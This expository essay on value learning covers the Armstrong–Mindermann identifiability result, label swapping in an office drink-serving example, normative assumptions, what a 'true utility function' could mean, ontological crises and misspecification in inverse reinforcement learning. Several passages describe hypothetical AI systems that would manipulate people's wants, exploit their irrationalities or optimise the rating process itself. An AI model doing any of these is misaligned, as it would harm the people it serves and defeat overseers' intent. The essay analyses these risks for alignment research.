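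The bounds depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann require one in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or searching for the largest reward, take little code. In a contrived language, the reasonable account could be written as the single character "0" and everything else could be enormously long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Counting running time as well as length does not help either. The indifferent planner does not use its reward function, so running it takes no longer than computing π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts, but a program could get around this requirement by using the indifferent account in half of all situations and the rational one in the other half.

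Armstrong and Mindermann's other main claim is that the reasonable account is complex, because it must describe each bias in great detail to show where a person goes wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to give the size of that effect for each good and each person.

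Much of this detail also seems to depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions changes what people say about their own values. Thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple procedure for inferring what people want from what they do.

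If both claims are right, an agent that prefers simple explanations would put most of its confidence in explanations that no person would accept.

### Is the reasonable account really more complex?

The claim about complexity drew most of the criticism. NIPS (2018) published three reviews of the submitted version. One reviewer thought the paper excellent and a good reason to do more work on modelling human irrationality. Another said it made strong claims with few facts to support them, and noted that no human performed any task in the paper. This reviewer also pointed out that existing methods do not recover the true reward function but still perform nearly as well, with some guarantees.

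The remaining reviewer questioned the proof's assumption that a description of the person's biases adds more than 5*C* to the length of a program for her policy, where *C* is a constant that depends on the language. The reviewer called this strong and unjustified, and thought the 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work. If *C* is large, "among the simplest accounts" also means little, because the number of accounts in that group grows exponentially with *C*. The reviewer added that Everitt and others had already proved the theorem about regret. After reading the authors' answer, the reviewer found the reasons for the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the theorem about regret.

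In the published version, the complexity of the reasonable account is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. A critic writing online objected that these arguments show only that the account is complex, when it would have to be more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. That shortest program might itself contain her goal and a method for pursuing it. The degenerate accounts would then have to include the same program plus their extra lines, so the reasonable account would be the simplest. The critic added that the same argument could be used against physics, since the laws of nature can always be replaced with the statement that whatever happened had to happen.

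Armstrong replied that the reasonable account has to specify both the behaviour and how far each action falls short of what the person wants. In the rational account that shortfall is always zero. A program for the reasonable account must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the behaviour and the shortfalls. He conceded that there might be a simple way to compute the shortfalls from the behaviour alone, but nobody has found one. The critic answered that this assumes what is in dispute. I think the critic is right that the conjecture is open, though the critic also suspected that simplicity is not enough, since a better theory of the brain may not divide people into a planner and a reward function at all.

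The bound on the reversed account does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable account were the simplest of all, its reverse would be at most *c* binary digits longer. A prior that halves with each extra digit would favour the reasonable account by at most $2^c$ to 1, or about a thousand to one if the reversal takes ten digits. That would help if the shorter account were sure to be the right one, but no evidence could add to it, and a different programming language could make the prior favour the reversed account instead. Two physical theories that predict the same events in every experiment are usually equally useful, but these two accounts lead an agent to serve opposite drinks.

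### Swapping the labels in rule B

The office agent shows the same thing without any theory of complexity. Take rule B, with its 95% and 70% for picking tea, and swap the labels "wants tea" and "wants coffee" throughout. For any evidence *e*,

$$P_{\text{swapped}}(e \mid \text{wants tea}) = P_B(e \mid \text{wants coffee})$$

and the other way round. If both wants are equally probable at first, the two rules give every possible record the same total probability. After the 100 mornings with 70 teas, rule B puts the odds at about 10¹⁴ to 1 for coffee, and the swapped rule puts them at 10¹⁴ to 1 for tea.

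The swap has to cover every context. Suppose the designer extends rule B to conversation, so that a person who wants coffee says so 90% of the time when asked. Under the swapped rule, a person who wants tea says "coffee" 90% of the time, so a year of interviews supports both rules equally. Ratings and comparisons, which developers use to train chatbots, are behaviour too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the lack of a robust way to identify rewards among the difficulties of learning from demonstrations. But as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), learning from feedback also requires the designer to assume a model of human preferences, explicitly or not.

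The swapped rule sounds absurd because it describes people who lean away from what they want. The agent can't reject the rule for that reason, because to the agent "wants tea" means only that serving tea scores 1.

Data can settle other disagreements, such as one between rule B and a new rule D. Rule C covered only mornings when tea was the default, while rule D applies the same 70% whatever the default is. Rule B describes people who put up with defaults, so it implies that someone who wants coffee will pick tea only 5% of the time if coffee becomes the default.

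| Account of the person | Picks tea when tea is the default | Picks tea when coffee is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Rule B, wants coffee | 70% | 5% |
| Rule B swapped, wants tea | 70% | 5% |
| Rule D, wants tea | 70% | 70% |
| Rule D swapped, wants coffee | 70% | 70% |

No record made with tea as the default can separate these four accounts. Suppose the designer makes coffee the default for 20 mornings and the person picks tea once. The odds in favour of rule B over rule D are then

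$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95^{19}}{0.70 \times 0.30^{19}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{8}$$

The experiment shows that this person goes along with defaults, but it gives no evidence for choosing between rule B and its swapped version. Anyone who took it as proof that she wants coffee would have already ruled out the swapped rule, probably without noticing. An experiment can show that we are wrong about what people do in some circumstance, but not about which of their actions express what they want.

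### Predicting a person and interpreting her

People work out what others want every day, and often agree about it, which makes the theorem hard to believe. Armstrong's explanation distinguishes predicting a person from interpreting her. In an online exchange, he called the predictive model *P* and the interpretive model *Q*. *P* forecasts what a person will do, and an observer can check the forecast against what she does. *Q* turns that behaviour into a reward function. Under the simplest versions of *Q*, either everything she does is rational or everything she does is random.

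In Armstrong's example, a person held at gunpoint says that she is as happy as can be. A good *P* predicts that she will say so. With a sensible *Q*, the agent concludes that she is lying, but with a *Q* that treats people as always rational, it concludes that she enjoys being threatened.

Another participant objected that keeping two models is odd, since designers normally write one, in which wants are hidden causes of behaviour. They added that an agent with a bad *Q* will do badly whatever else it has. The objection is fair as a point about design, and rule B is a single model of that kind. But the label swap changes how rule B interprets people without changing any of its predictions, so a single model still contains an interpretation that no one can test by checking its predictions.

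*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a post by Armstrong, credits empathy for people's everyday skill at inferring wants from behaviour. He suggests that evolution gave people a shared way of doing this, and that they use the inferred wants to predict one another, so interpretation and prediction feel like one ability. A machine can learn to predict by other means. It could have every video feed in the world, perfect forecasts and the power to manipulate anyone, and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

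Veedrac, the reader whose objection had prompted the post, was not persuaded. Veedrac argued that some things are hotter than others even though temperature scales are arbitrary and could give hotter things lower numbers. Likewise, Veedrac thought, people have preferences as a matter of fact, and the theorem applies to mathematical functions rather than to physical people with feelings. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in people, and thought it enough that people can find them in one another. Both accepted that the modeller chooses the numbers, so Veedrac's objection gives a designer hope that there are preferences to find, but no method for finding them from behaviour.

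A system that predicts people's behaviour well but misinterprets it can do harm. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that such a system may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. Knowing what people will do makes any system more powerful, and knowing their irrationalities lets it exploit them.

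Manipulation itself can be interpreted in several ways. When a pushy advertisement gets someone to buy a product, she may be rational and want the product whenever she has seen the advertisement, or her wants may never have changed and the advertisement overrode them. Both accounts fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent with even slight confidence in the first account may gain by overriding people, if the wants it can give them are easy enough to satisfy.

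### How small can a normative assumption be?

If people agree about one another's wants, and behaviour and simplicity alone cannot account for that agreement, they must share further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that can distinguish between two pairs (*p*, *R*) that produce the same policy.

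In the office example, the designer can exclude the swapped rule with one bit of information, the assumption that people who are asked what they want answer correctly more often than not. Under rule B, 90% of interview answers are right, and under the swapped version 10% are. If errors are independent from one interview to the next, repeated questions then reveal what each person wants, and a survey can estimate the 0.70 in rule B.

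But that assumption is too weak when errors consistently go in one direction. A worker whose boss sells coffee may say "coffee" every time. The designer could add that answers to a boss don't count, then make an exception for people who are not afraid of their boss, and so on. Armstrong makes a similar point about the three degenerate accounts. Two bits of information rule them all out, but other accounts nearly as bad will fit the new information. A designer who adds enough to exclude those has more or less written the reasonable account by hand.

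He tried several candidate assumptions. One is that stated regret is accurate, so a person who says she regrets the coffee did not want it. If her actions usually match what she says afterwards, the agent can conclude that she is mostly rational, and a preference for simple explanations becomes useful again. In *Normative assumptions*, the post on regret, he warns that unless other assumptions balance it, this one would produce an agent that merely minimises regret, which it might do by making sure the worker never hears about the better drinks. He suggests asking people whether the regret they expressed in a given situation was genuine, and assuming that those answers are correct.

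Another candidate comes from work on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are expected to like them. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under certain technical conditions, a learner can recover the unbiased factors behind people's judgements if everyone's judgement depends on all of those factors and no irrelevant factor sways everybody. These two assumptions about people are short and cover a whole population. But the second fails for a bias that all people share, and many of the best-documented biases are very common.

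Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. A poker player with a strong hand calls a bet from an opponent who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If an observer could read her reasoning as a program, they could check whether the line that estimates her chances uses the cards or the opponent's behaviour. This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain are not named.

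Armstrong's later *Research Agenda v0.9* relies on many small judgements instead of one assumption. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises it, the agent collects partial preferences, which are simple comparisons in which a person holds *A* to be better than *B*, along with the mental model the person was using at the time. It sorts these by level, with preferences about preferences above preferences about drinks, and combines them from the top down into a utility function over histories. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast *AIAP*, the AI does most of the inferring, and people have to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the learning method. Armstrong holds that no observation bears on a normative assumption, so none is correct or incorrect in itself, and that each should be judged by whether it gives a good definition of what people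 want.

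## What "the true utility function" refers to

To judge a definition of what people want, designers need some idea of what it should capture. Bayes' rule does not supply one, because it calculates the probability that a candidate utility function is the true one in the same way whatever "true" means.

Writers on value learning have used a person's "true utility function" to mean several different things, and some doubt that the phrase refers to anything. By contrast, "the true probability of heads" for a coin clearly refers to the share of heads in a very long run of tosses.

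### A value that somebody assigned

Inside a formal model, "the true utility function" has a clear meaning. In an assistance game, it is the utility function given by the θ drawn at the start. Milli and Dragan could score their robots' guesses because the experimenters had told each participant which colours were safe. In Minecraft, the blueprint served the same purpose.

Arbital shows the limits of this usage with the example of an agent whose liking for cake depends on who shot Kennedy. The entry puts "correct" in quotation marks and adds that a utility function is correct relative to the agent's meta-utility function. A second agent with a different meta-utility function could agree with the first about every fact of the assassination and call another utility function correct, without either being wrong about history.

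A proof that an agent finds the true θ shows that it finds whatever value the model assigns to θ. Nobody has drawn a θ for a real office worker, so the designer has to decide whether θ stands for something in her brain, her habits or her past.

### The candidate that predicts best

A designer could let the evidence decide, and define the true utility function as the candidate that an observer would settle on after watching the person forever. Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out which candidate this is when none of them describes the evidence correctly. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the way the evidence actually comes about. If *p(e)* is how often the evidence *e* really occurs and $q_U(e)$ is the probability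 that the likelihood gives it under *U*, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q_U) = \sum_e p(e) \ln \frac{p(e)}{q_U(e)}$$

It is zero if the predictions are exactly right and grows as they get worse. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a worker who picks tea on 70% of mornings, rule A gives

$$D_{\text{tea}} = 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.03, \qquad D_{\text{coffee}} = 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.58$$

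Each pick multiplies the odds for tea by $e^{D_{\text{coffee}} - D_{\text{tea}}}$ on average. The exponent is about 0.5545 nats, so 100 picks multiply the odds by $e^{55.45}$, which gives the odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 that the agent with rule A reached.

The best-fitting utility function is an attractive referent because it nearly always exists, but it may fit badly. Suppose the worker picks tea on 51% of mornings. Under rule A, the divergence is 0.21 nats for "wants tea" and 0.24 for "wants coffee". Both describe somebody who hardly cares poorly, yet after 1,000 mornings the odds for "wants tea" are about 10¹² to 1. The posterior depends on how well the candidates predict relative to each other, so an agent can be almost certain of a candidate that predicts badly.

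The best fit also depends on which situations the agent observes. Suppose a worker drinks tea on 70% of mornings when tea is the default and on 5% when coffee is. An agent with rule A, which ignores defaults, will conclude that she wants tea if tea is always the default when it observes her. If the office alternates the default, she picks tea on 37.5% of mornings, and the agent concludes that she wants coffee. It would conclude that she wants tea only if tea were the default on more than about 69% of mornings, even though her wants are the same under every schedule.

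Choosing the rule by fit as well is not a reliable way to avoid both problems, because two rules that call for opposite drinks can both have a divergence of zero, as rules B and C do for the worker who picks tea 70% of the time.

### Predicting the mistakes too

Zero divergence may even be evidence against a candidate. Yudkowsky argues this in a passage that *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes in full and then debates. People who rate an AI system's outputs make systematic errors, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best explanation of their ratings will predict those errors too, so it will describe how people rate rather than what they want. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximized what the ratings refer to would kill the raters.

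Suppose the office agent serves the same tea in a plain cup and in a handsome one, and the worker rates the handsome cup higher 90 times in 100. A likelihood in which ratings depend only on the drink predicts 50 in 100, which diverges from the observed ratings by 0.37 nats per comparison. A likelihood in which the cup also counts can predict the ratings exactly, so the evidence favours it, and an agent that maximises ratings will spend its budget on handsome cups. The ratings would be the same whether the cup misled her or she enjoys tea more from a good cup.

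Eli Tyre, whose doubts open the debate, could see that a reward model learned from such ratings would be wrong in places, but not why this should be fatal. He thought people would lose some value in those places and keep the rest. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that an approximation does no harm as long as it is roughly right everywhere. He thought ratings are wildly wrong in many circumstances. A familiar, milder example is that people's reports of how happy they are during an activity match poorly with their forecasts beforehand and their memories afterwards. When Wentworth visits a theme park, queues take up 95% of his time and perhaps 30% of what he remembers.

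Tyre then imagined giving a powerful AI system a trillion examples of situations that he would call happy, including awkward cases. His own concept of happiness is vague, but enough examples might settle every boundary that matters. He would not mind if the system also counted computer emulations of happy people, but he would be horrified if it counted figures that acted as if they were having fun but felt nothing.

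Wentworth agreed that the system would form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thought it would do so even without labelled examples. If designers managed to aim its planning at that concept, he thought things might turn out all right. But he expected training on ratings to aim its planning at the rating process instead. He added that Yudkowsky would probably doubt that the system would form the human concept at all. If Wentworth is right, a system can accurately represent what its designers mean and still pursue something else, and predicting the raters better will not correct this.

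### Something in the brain

People's choices and ratings are outward behavior, but "the true utility function" may refer to something inside them. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts by rejecting the economist's notion of preference, which treats a person as a black box that takes in the state of the world and returns a choice. In one test, children point at a tray with two treats or a tray with five, knowing that they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five. An observer who models their choices as preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

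A black box also gives no guidance when circumstances change. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala guesses that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made a new kind of travel possible. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, could not have worked out that the change would be acceptable.

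Sotala's own definition draws on reinforcement learning, in which a value function estimates the reward the learner can expect from each situation onwards. He proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain might store at least part of the value function as affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept. This would explain why feelings spread in the way that estimates of reward do. For example, someone attacked on a certain street may come to fear the thought of walking there.

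If this is right, what a worker wants is a fact about her, and psychologists could in time measure it. But *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) reports extensive debate over whether brains explicitly represent the values of actions, though it also argues that the rival models still rely on value in some way. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying a person's values with the brain's explicit estimates of value or reward is incomplete, because reward can also be located elsewhere in thought.

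Even a complete neuroscience would not determine whether the true utility function refers to what a person wants or what they like. Wanting and liking depend on distinct neural processes, and an experimenter can suppress one without the other. Sotala focuses on liking because wanting without liking seems to him closer to a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Choosing liking is also a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. If a worker craves coffee but enjoys tea, a neuroscientist who had found both the craving and the enjoyment would still not know which drink the agent should serve.

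### Reward as evidence of value

Sotala builds values out of past rewards. Some more recent work treats rewards as signals about a value that exists independently of them. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) begins with a puzzle about standard reinforcement learning, in which one number is both the learner's training signal and its goal. If that number corresponds to the innate signals people get from food, sex and injury, then science and love are only means to those signals, and the ideal life is to press a button that triggers the pleasant ones. If it corresponds to the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, then it is hard to explain how anyone learned those goals without already having something to aim at.

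His solution separates the two jobs by treating a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, much as a retinal signal is evidence about how far away an object is. Someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward. The button is no longer tempting, because pressing it only creates misleading evidence, like an optical illusion whose cause is known.

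A hidden parameter θ fixes basic value, and the agent updates its probabilities for θ after every observation. De Font-Reaulx states that these probabilities concentrate on the true θ if the model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. Without those conditions, the agent ends up with the best-fitting value of θ, as in Berk's theorem. A simpler method, which only nudges a running estimate towards each new signal, needs the signal to be right on average. In his example of failure, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proves a bound on the losses of an agent that never perceives its reward but can estimate it by experiment, possibly at some loss. The setting assumes that a suitable experiment exists, which is the point in dispute for a person's values.

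De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation and does not claim that it is anything outside the mind. One can fully explain the behaviour of Kurt, who pursues holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy. He says it is a further question whether anything in the world makes representations like Kurt's accurate. An agent built to help Kurt would need an answer to that question.

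Wentworth proposes an answer in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, written with a colleague in 2024. Their example is a television showing a computer-generated film of a strange object. The object doesn't exist, but viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that a shiny spot will still be there later. It counts as a thing to the extent that treating the pictures as views of one object makes them easier to describe. On this account, a person's values are a thing to the extent that one consistent valuation gives a compact description of the reward signals in that person's brain. There might be no such description for people, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

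On this account, a change in someone's values is different from a change in their beliefs about those values. Ageing and pregnancy alter the signals themselves over a long period, so describing one valuation before and another after is shorter than describing a single valuation throughout. But a person who thought he wanted power, and finds he is squeamish about stepping on others to get it, has probably been squeamish all along and only now noticed. De Font-Reaulx, by contrast, holds that basic value never changes. The two views can lead to different descriptions of rats, which normally dislike very salty water but start to want and like it when they lack salt. A commenter suggested that the rats had valued a balanced body throughout. The reply was that this is the right description if it is the more compact one.

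Tampering is harder to deal with. If half of a television screen turns blue, viewers blame the set, not the object it shows. Wentworth and his colleague say that people should likewise blame a drug for the rush it causes. A commenter objected that some people say they like the drug. In a discussion of the same theory, another reader argued that any disturbance of the signals can be described either as an error or as part of what the person truly values. Some people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them wonderful experiences for the rest of their lives, while others see no reason to refuse. No further evidence could settle which of them had read the signals correctly.

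Wentworth considered this an ordinary kind of uncertainty. In the standard statistical model of a gas, someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, yet temperature is a useful quantity. So a quantity can be meaningful even when the evidence doesn't fully determine it. But the remaining doubt about a gas is tiny, whereas the two views of the machine lead to opposite lives. The compact valuation is another best-fitting utility function, fitted to signals inside the brain instead of to behaviour, and two people can fit it differently.

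### What the person would say

"The true utility function" may refer to a judgement that a person would make rather than a state that she is in. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that AI systems should learn those values statistically and evaluate outcomes from people's perspective.

An agent that evaluated each future from the perspective of the people living in it could do well by changing those people. It might persuade the worker to love hot water, which costs nothing. Her later self would rate a future full of hot water at 1, while her present self might rate it at 0.1. Hibbard proposes a utility function with three arguments, which evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. The hot-water plan fails if the present worker scores it. But an agent that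 always used her present perspective would keep acting on her mistakes even after she recognized them. Hibbard discusses AI systems that adapt as humanity's values evolve, and somebody has to decide which changes of mind should count.

Her answers also depend on what the agent shows her. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that learns what a person wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but few of its pictures show it. If the person marks down only the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the system may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

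Proposals that rely on ideal reflection assume such limits away. In this approach, called indirect normativity, the designers describe a process that would find the right goal, instead of describing the goal. Examples include coherent extrapolated volition and Christiano's simulated person who deliberates for a very long time. But different processes may reach different conclusions. In a discussion of value learning, Shah accepted that a person who hears convincing moral argument A but not B could end up with different life goals from one who hears B but not A. Another participant hoped that, without manipulation, his own conclusions would still cluster around what he now considers most important.

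If the endpoints of reflection cluster, "the true utility function" has something usable to refer to, and if they don't, the designer has to choose an order for the arguments. Either way, the likelihood becomes harder to write, because it has to specify how probable it is that the worker drank tea this morning, given what the worker would endorse at the end of a process that nobody has run.

### When the picture of the world changes

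A utility function can only score a world that the agent describes in terms the function applies to. Those terms, the kinds of things and states the agent takes to exist, make up its ontology. If the agent improves its ontology, its goal may stop making sense, which de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

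De Blanc proposes translating the goal with a map φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. If *U* scores old states, then $U \circ \phi$ scores a new state by averaging *U* over those probabilities. To find φ, he pairs it with a map in the opposite direction and requires each model to approximately reproduce the other's predictions. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give nearly what the new model predicts. The same should hold for sensor readings, and when starting from the old model instead. He looks for the maps that minimize the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the two sets of predictions.

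He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can detect when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The first three columns below are based on his best result from ten runs of a simple search. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

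| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method agrees with intuition about the right end. De Blanc allows that the agent might instead stand one step short of the end, since the corridor turned out longer than expected, though this stretches plausibility a bit. He can judge the result only by intuition, because the original goal did not cover corridors with five places. He calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large ontologies.

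The trouble can arise even with a goal that has nothing to do with human values. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. Using an atomic model of physics, they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also inspect the system's first world model and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. The system then works out nuclear physics, and the tool finds no carbon in its new model, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms.

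Suppose the system now considers nuclear physics 99.9999% probable. Every plan scores zero if nuclear physics is true, so the plans' expected scores differ only because of the one-in-a-million chance that carbon atoms of the old kind exist somewhere. The system will devote all its efforts to that possibility. Ideally it would work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms its programmers meant. *Ontology identification* poses the same task for a diamond maximizer with unlimited computing power, which shows that the problem is not a lack of intelligence.

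Soares concludes that a value learner must be able to find what the labels in its training data refer to in its own world model, and must still be able to do so when that model changes. The likelihood must meet the same requirement. For example, Everitt and Hutter's all-or-nothing rule no longer gives a probability if the agent starts to describe states in terms for which the candidate utility functions are undefined. Soares suggests that the system might infer what its training data described and reattach the labels whenever it finds a better model, but he thinks formalizing this idea will require new insights.

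Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had accepted part of this drawback. He cares about his dogs even when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy, so his concern depends on his model of the world rather than on what he sees. An agent designed this way would need descriptions of the things its designers care about, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and would search its learned model for a match. If nothing matches, it either fails or keeps searching. Hibbard regards these descriptions as assumptions about the environment, but thinks they are safe enough for agents in the physical world.

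People seem to manage such changes without a formula. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this with the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for the old observations. The planets kept crossing the sky after astronomers adopted a sun-centred model, and people's values should by default survive a new physics in the same way. In an online exchange about the diamond example, one participant said that students do not usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in God can greatly change a person's goals.

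Wentworth's ghosts are a case of the second kind. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, and does not just want to believe they are, but ghosts do not exist. *The Pointers Problem* generalizes from this. Most of what people care about, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, consists of latent variables, which they infer and never observe directly. These variables belong to a person's own model of the world. Some, like trees, correspond to a pattern that an alien with a very different model could also recognize, while others, like ghosts, correspond to nothing.

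An AI system that adopts the person's model will get facts wrong, but her utility function may have no defined value in a better model. Wentworth notes that designers can fix a misspecified model in the machine but can't choose the person's model. He adds that her choices may not reveal her whole utility function even if she is perfectly rational and her planner is known. For example, she may care about the happiness of strangers whom her choices will never affect, and those choices won't show how much.

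### No fact of the matter

The phrase "the true utility function" may not refer to anything. Readers gave two reasons to think so in the comments on Shah's first post on value learning. The first is that people do contradictory things, so their choices violate the axioms that guarantee a utility function. The second is that the same person would have had different values after different experiences. Shah accepted that if one takes the second point seriously, the project of finding the true human utility function is doomed, as is any other design in which an AI system maximizes expected utility.

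Shah answered the first objection by imagining a ranking of every possible sequence of actions from best to worst. Some utility function makes the best sequence optimal, and we can call that the true one. It exists as long as the ranking does, however inconsistent people's actual choices are. One reader found this definition as obscure as the original phrase, because anyone who tried to produce the ranking would face many difficult judgements and always worry about having made a mistake by a standard that nobody can state. Shah maintained that there is in principle some best way to make those judgements, though he did not insist that it is independent of what people think.

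Even if "the true utility function" doesn't refer to anything determinate, it doesn't follow that any candidate will do. In the debate about ratings, Wentworth gives the example of Alice, who wants a "flurgle" but isn't sure whether that means a chair, a petunia or a volcano. Bob hands her a petunia. Her uncertainty about which one she wants doesn't mean she will be happy with whichever one she gets.

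Shah was less worried about small errors in learning the true utility function. An agent that makes them may do only slightly worse than the best possible, which would make it less urgent to settle exactly what the true utility function is. Another reader pointed to Eric Drexler's argument that technology could bring enormous gains by the standards of every value system that people hold, even though those systems conflict. Pursuing such gains does not require a single true utility function, but the agent would still have to learn what each group of people would count as a gain from what they say and do.

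## What a wrong likelihood costs

No designer will write a likelihood that matches people exactly, so the case for value learning depends on how much harm an inexact one does. If small errors do little harm, designers can start with a rough likelihood and improve it as they learn more about people. But if small errors can ruin the outcome, designers still have to get something exactly right, and they gain little by writing a likelihood instead of a goal.

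### Ninety-nine boring days

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans argued that a system can predict people almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what they want. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal can get all 100 right, but only if it also correctly represents how the task leads to the goal. If it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, it scores 98, and a designer who selects by accuracy will choose the first model. The mistake becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal appears and the chosen model predicts that she will ignore it.

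One might object that the right account should predict the details of behaviour better, since people who study for an exam do it differently from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. In language modelling, systems that treated a sentence as little more than a string of words had predicted text better than systems built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to believe in the structure.

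They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of writing. Working has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing earns a reward *R* that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. She waits eight days and works on the ninth. A fully rational person would work on the first day or not at all, so each day of waiting suggests that *R* is below 1. With a likelihood that allowed only for random slips, the learner assigned a very high probability after six days to her not caring about the task. When she finished it after all, the learner attributed all her behaviour to slips, and its estimate of *R* returned close to its starting value. With a second likelihood that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes, the probability that she did not care never became high. An assistant with the simpler likelihood might have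 cancelled the task on day six.

Wrong assumptions about what a person knew cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk.

### Errors that leave the goal intact

Examples like these do not tell a designer which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three likelihoods that researchers use most:

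- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where *Q* is the total reward she can expect if she takes it and then acts as well as possible. Rule A has this form.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

They assume unlimited data, so the learner settles on a reward function that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if its likelihood were right. They then ask which kinds of real behaviour still lead it to a usable reward function. A reward function is usable in a weak sense if it has the same best policies as the true one, and in a strong sense if it also ranks all other policies correctly.

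| Assumed likelihood | Errors after which the best policies are still right | Errors after which the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but no simple description covers them | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

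The Boltzmann entry in the middle column is good news for designers. Rule A assumes that people pick the drink they want 80% of the time. If the real figure is 55%, the agent still reaches the right answer, with odds of about a million to 1 after 100 typical mornings. If the real figure is 45%, it reaches the wrong answer with the same confidence. Rule A would also give the wrong answer for the worker in rule B who wants coffee but drinks tea on 70% of mornings, because that worker picks the wanted drink only 30% of the time.

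The guarantee also requires the learner to know how quickly the person discounts later rewards and what she expects her actions to lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite rankings). A wrong β still does no harm, but if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can reach 0.5, which means they are nearly unrelated.

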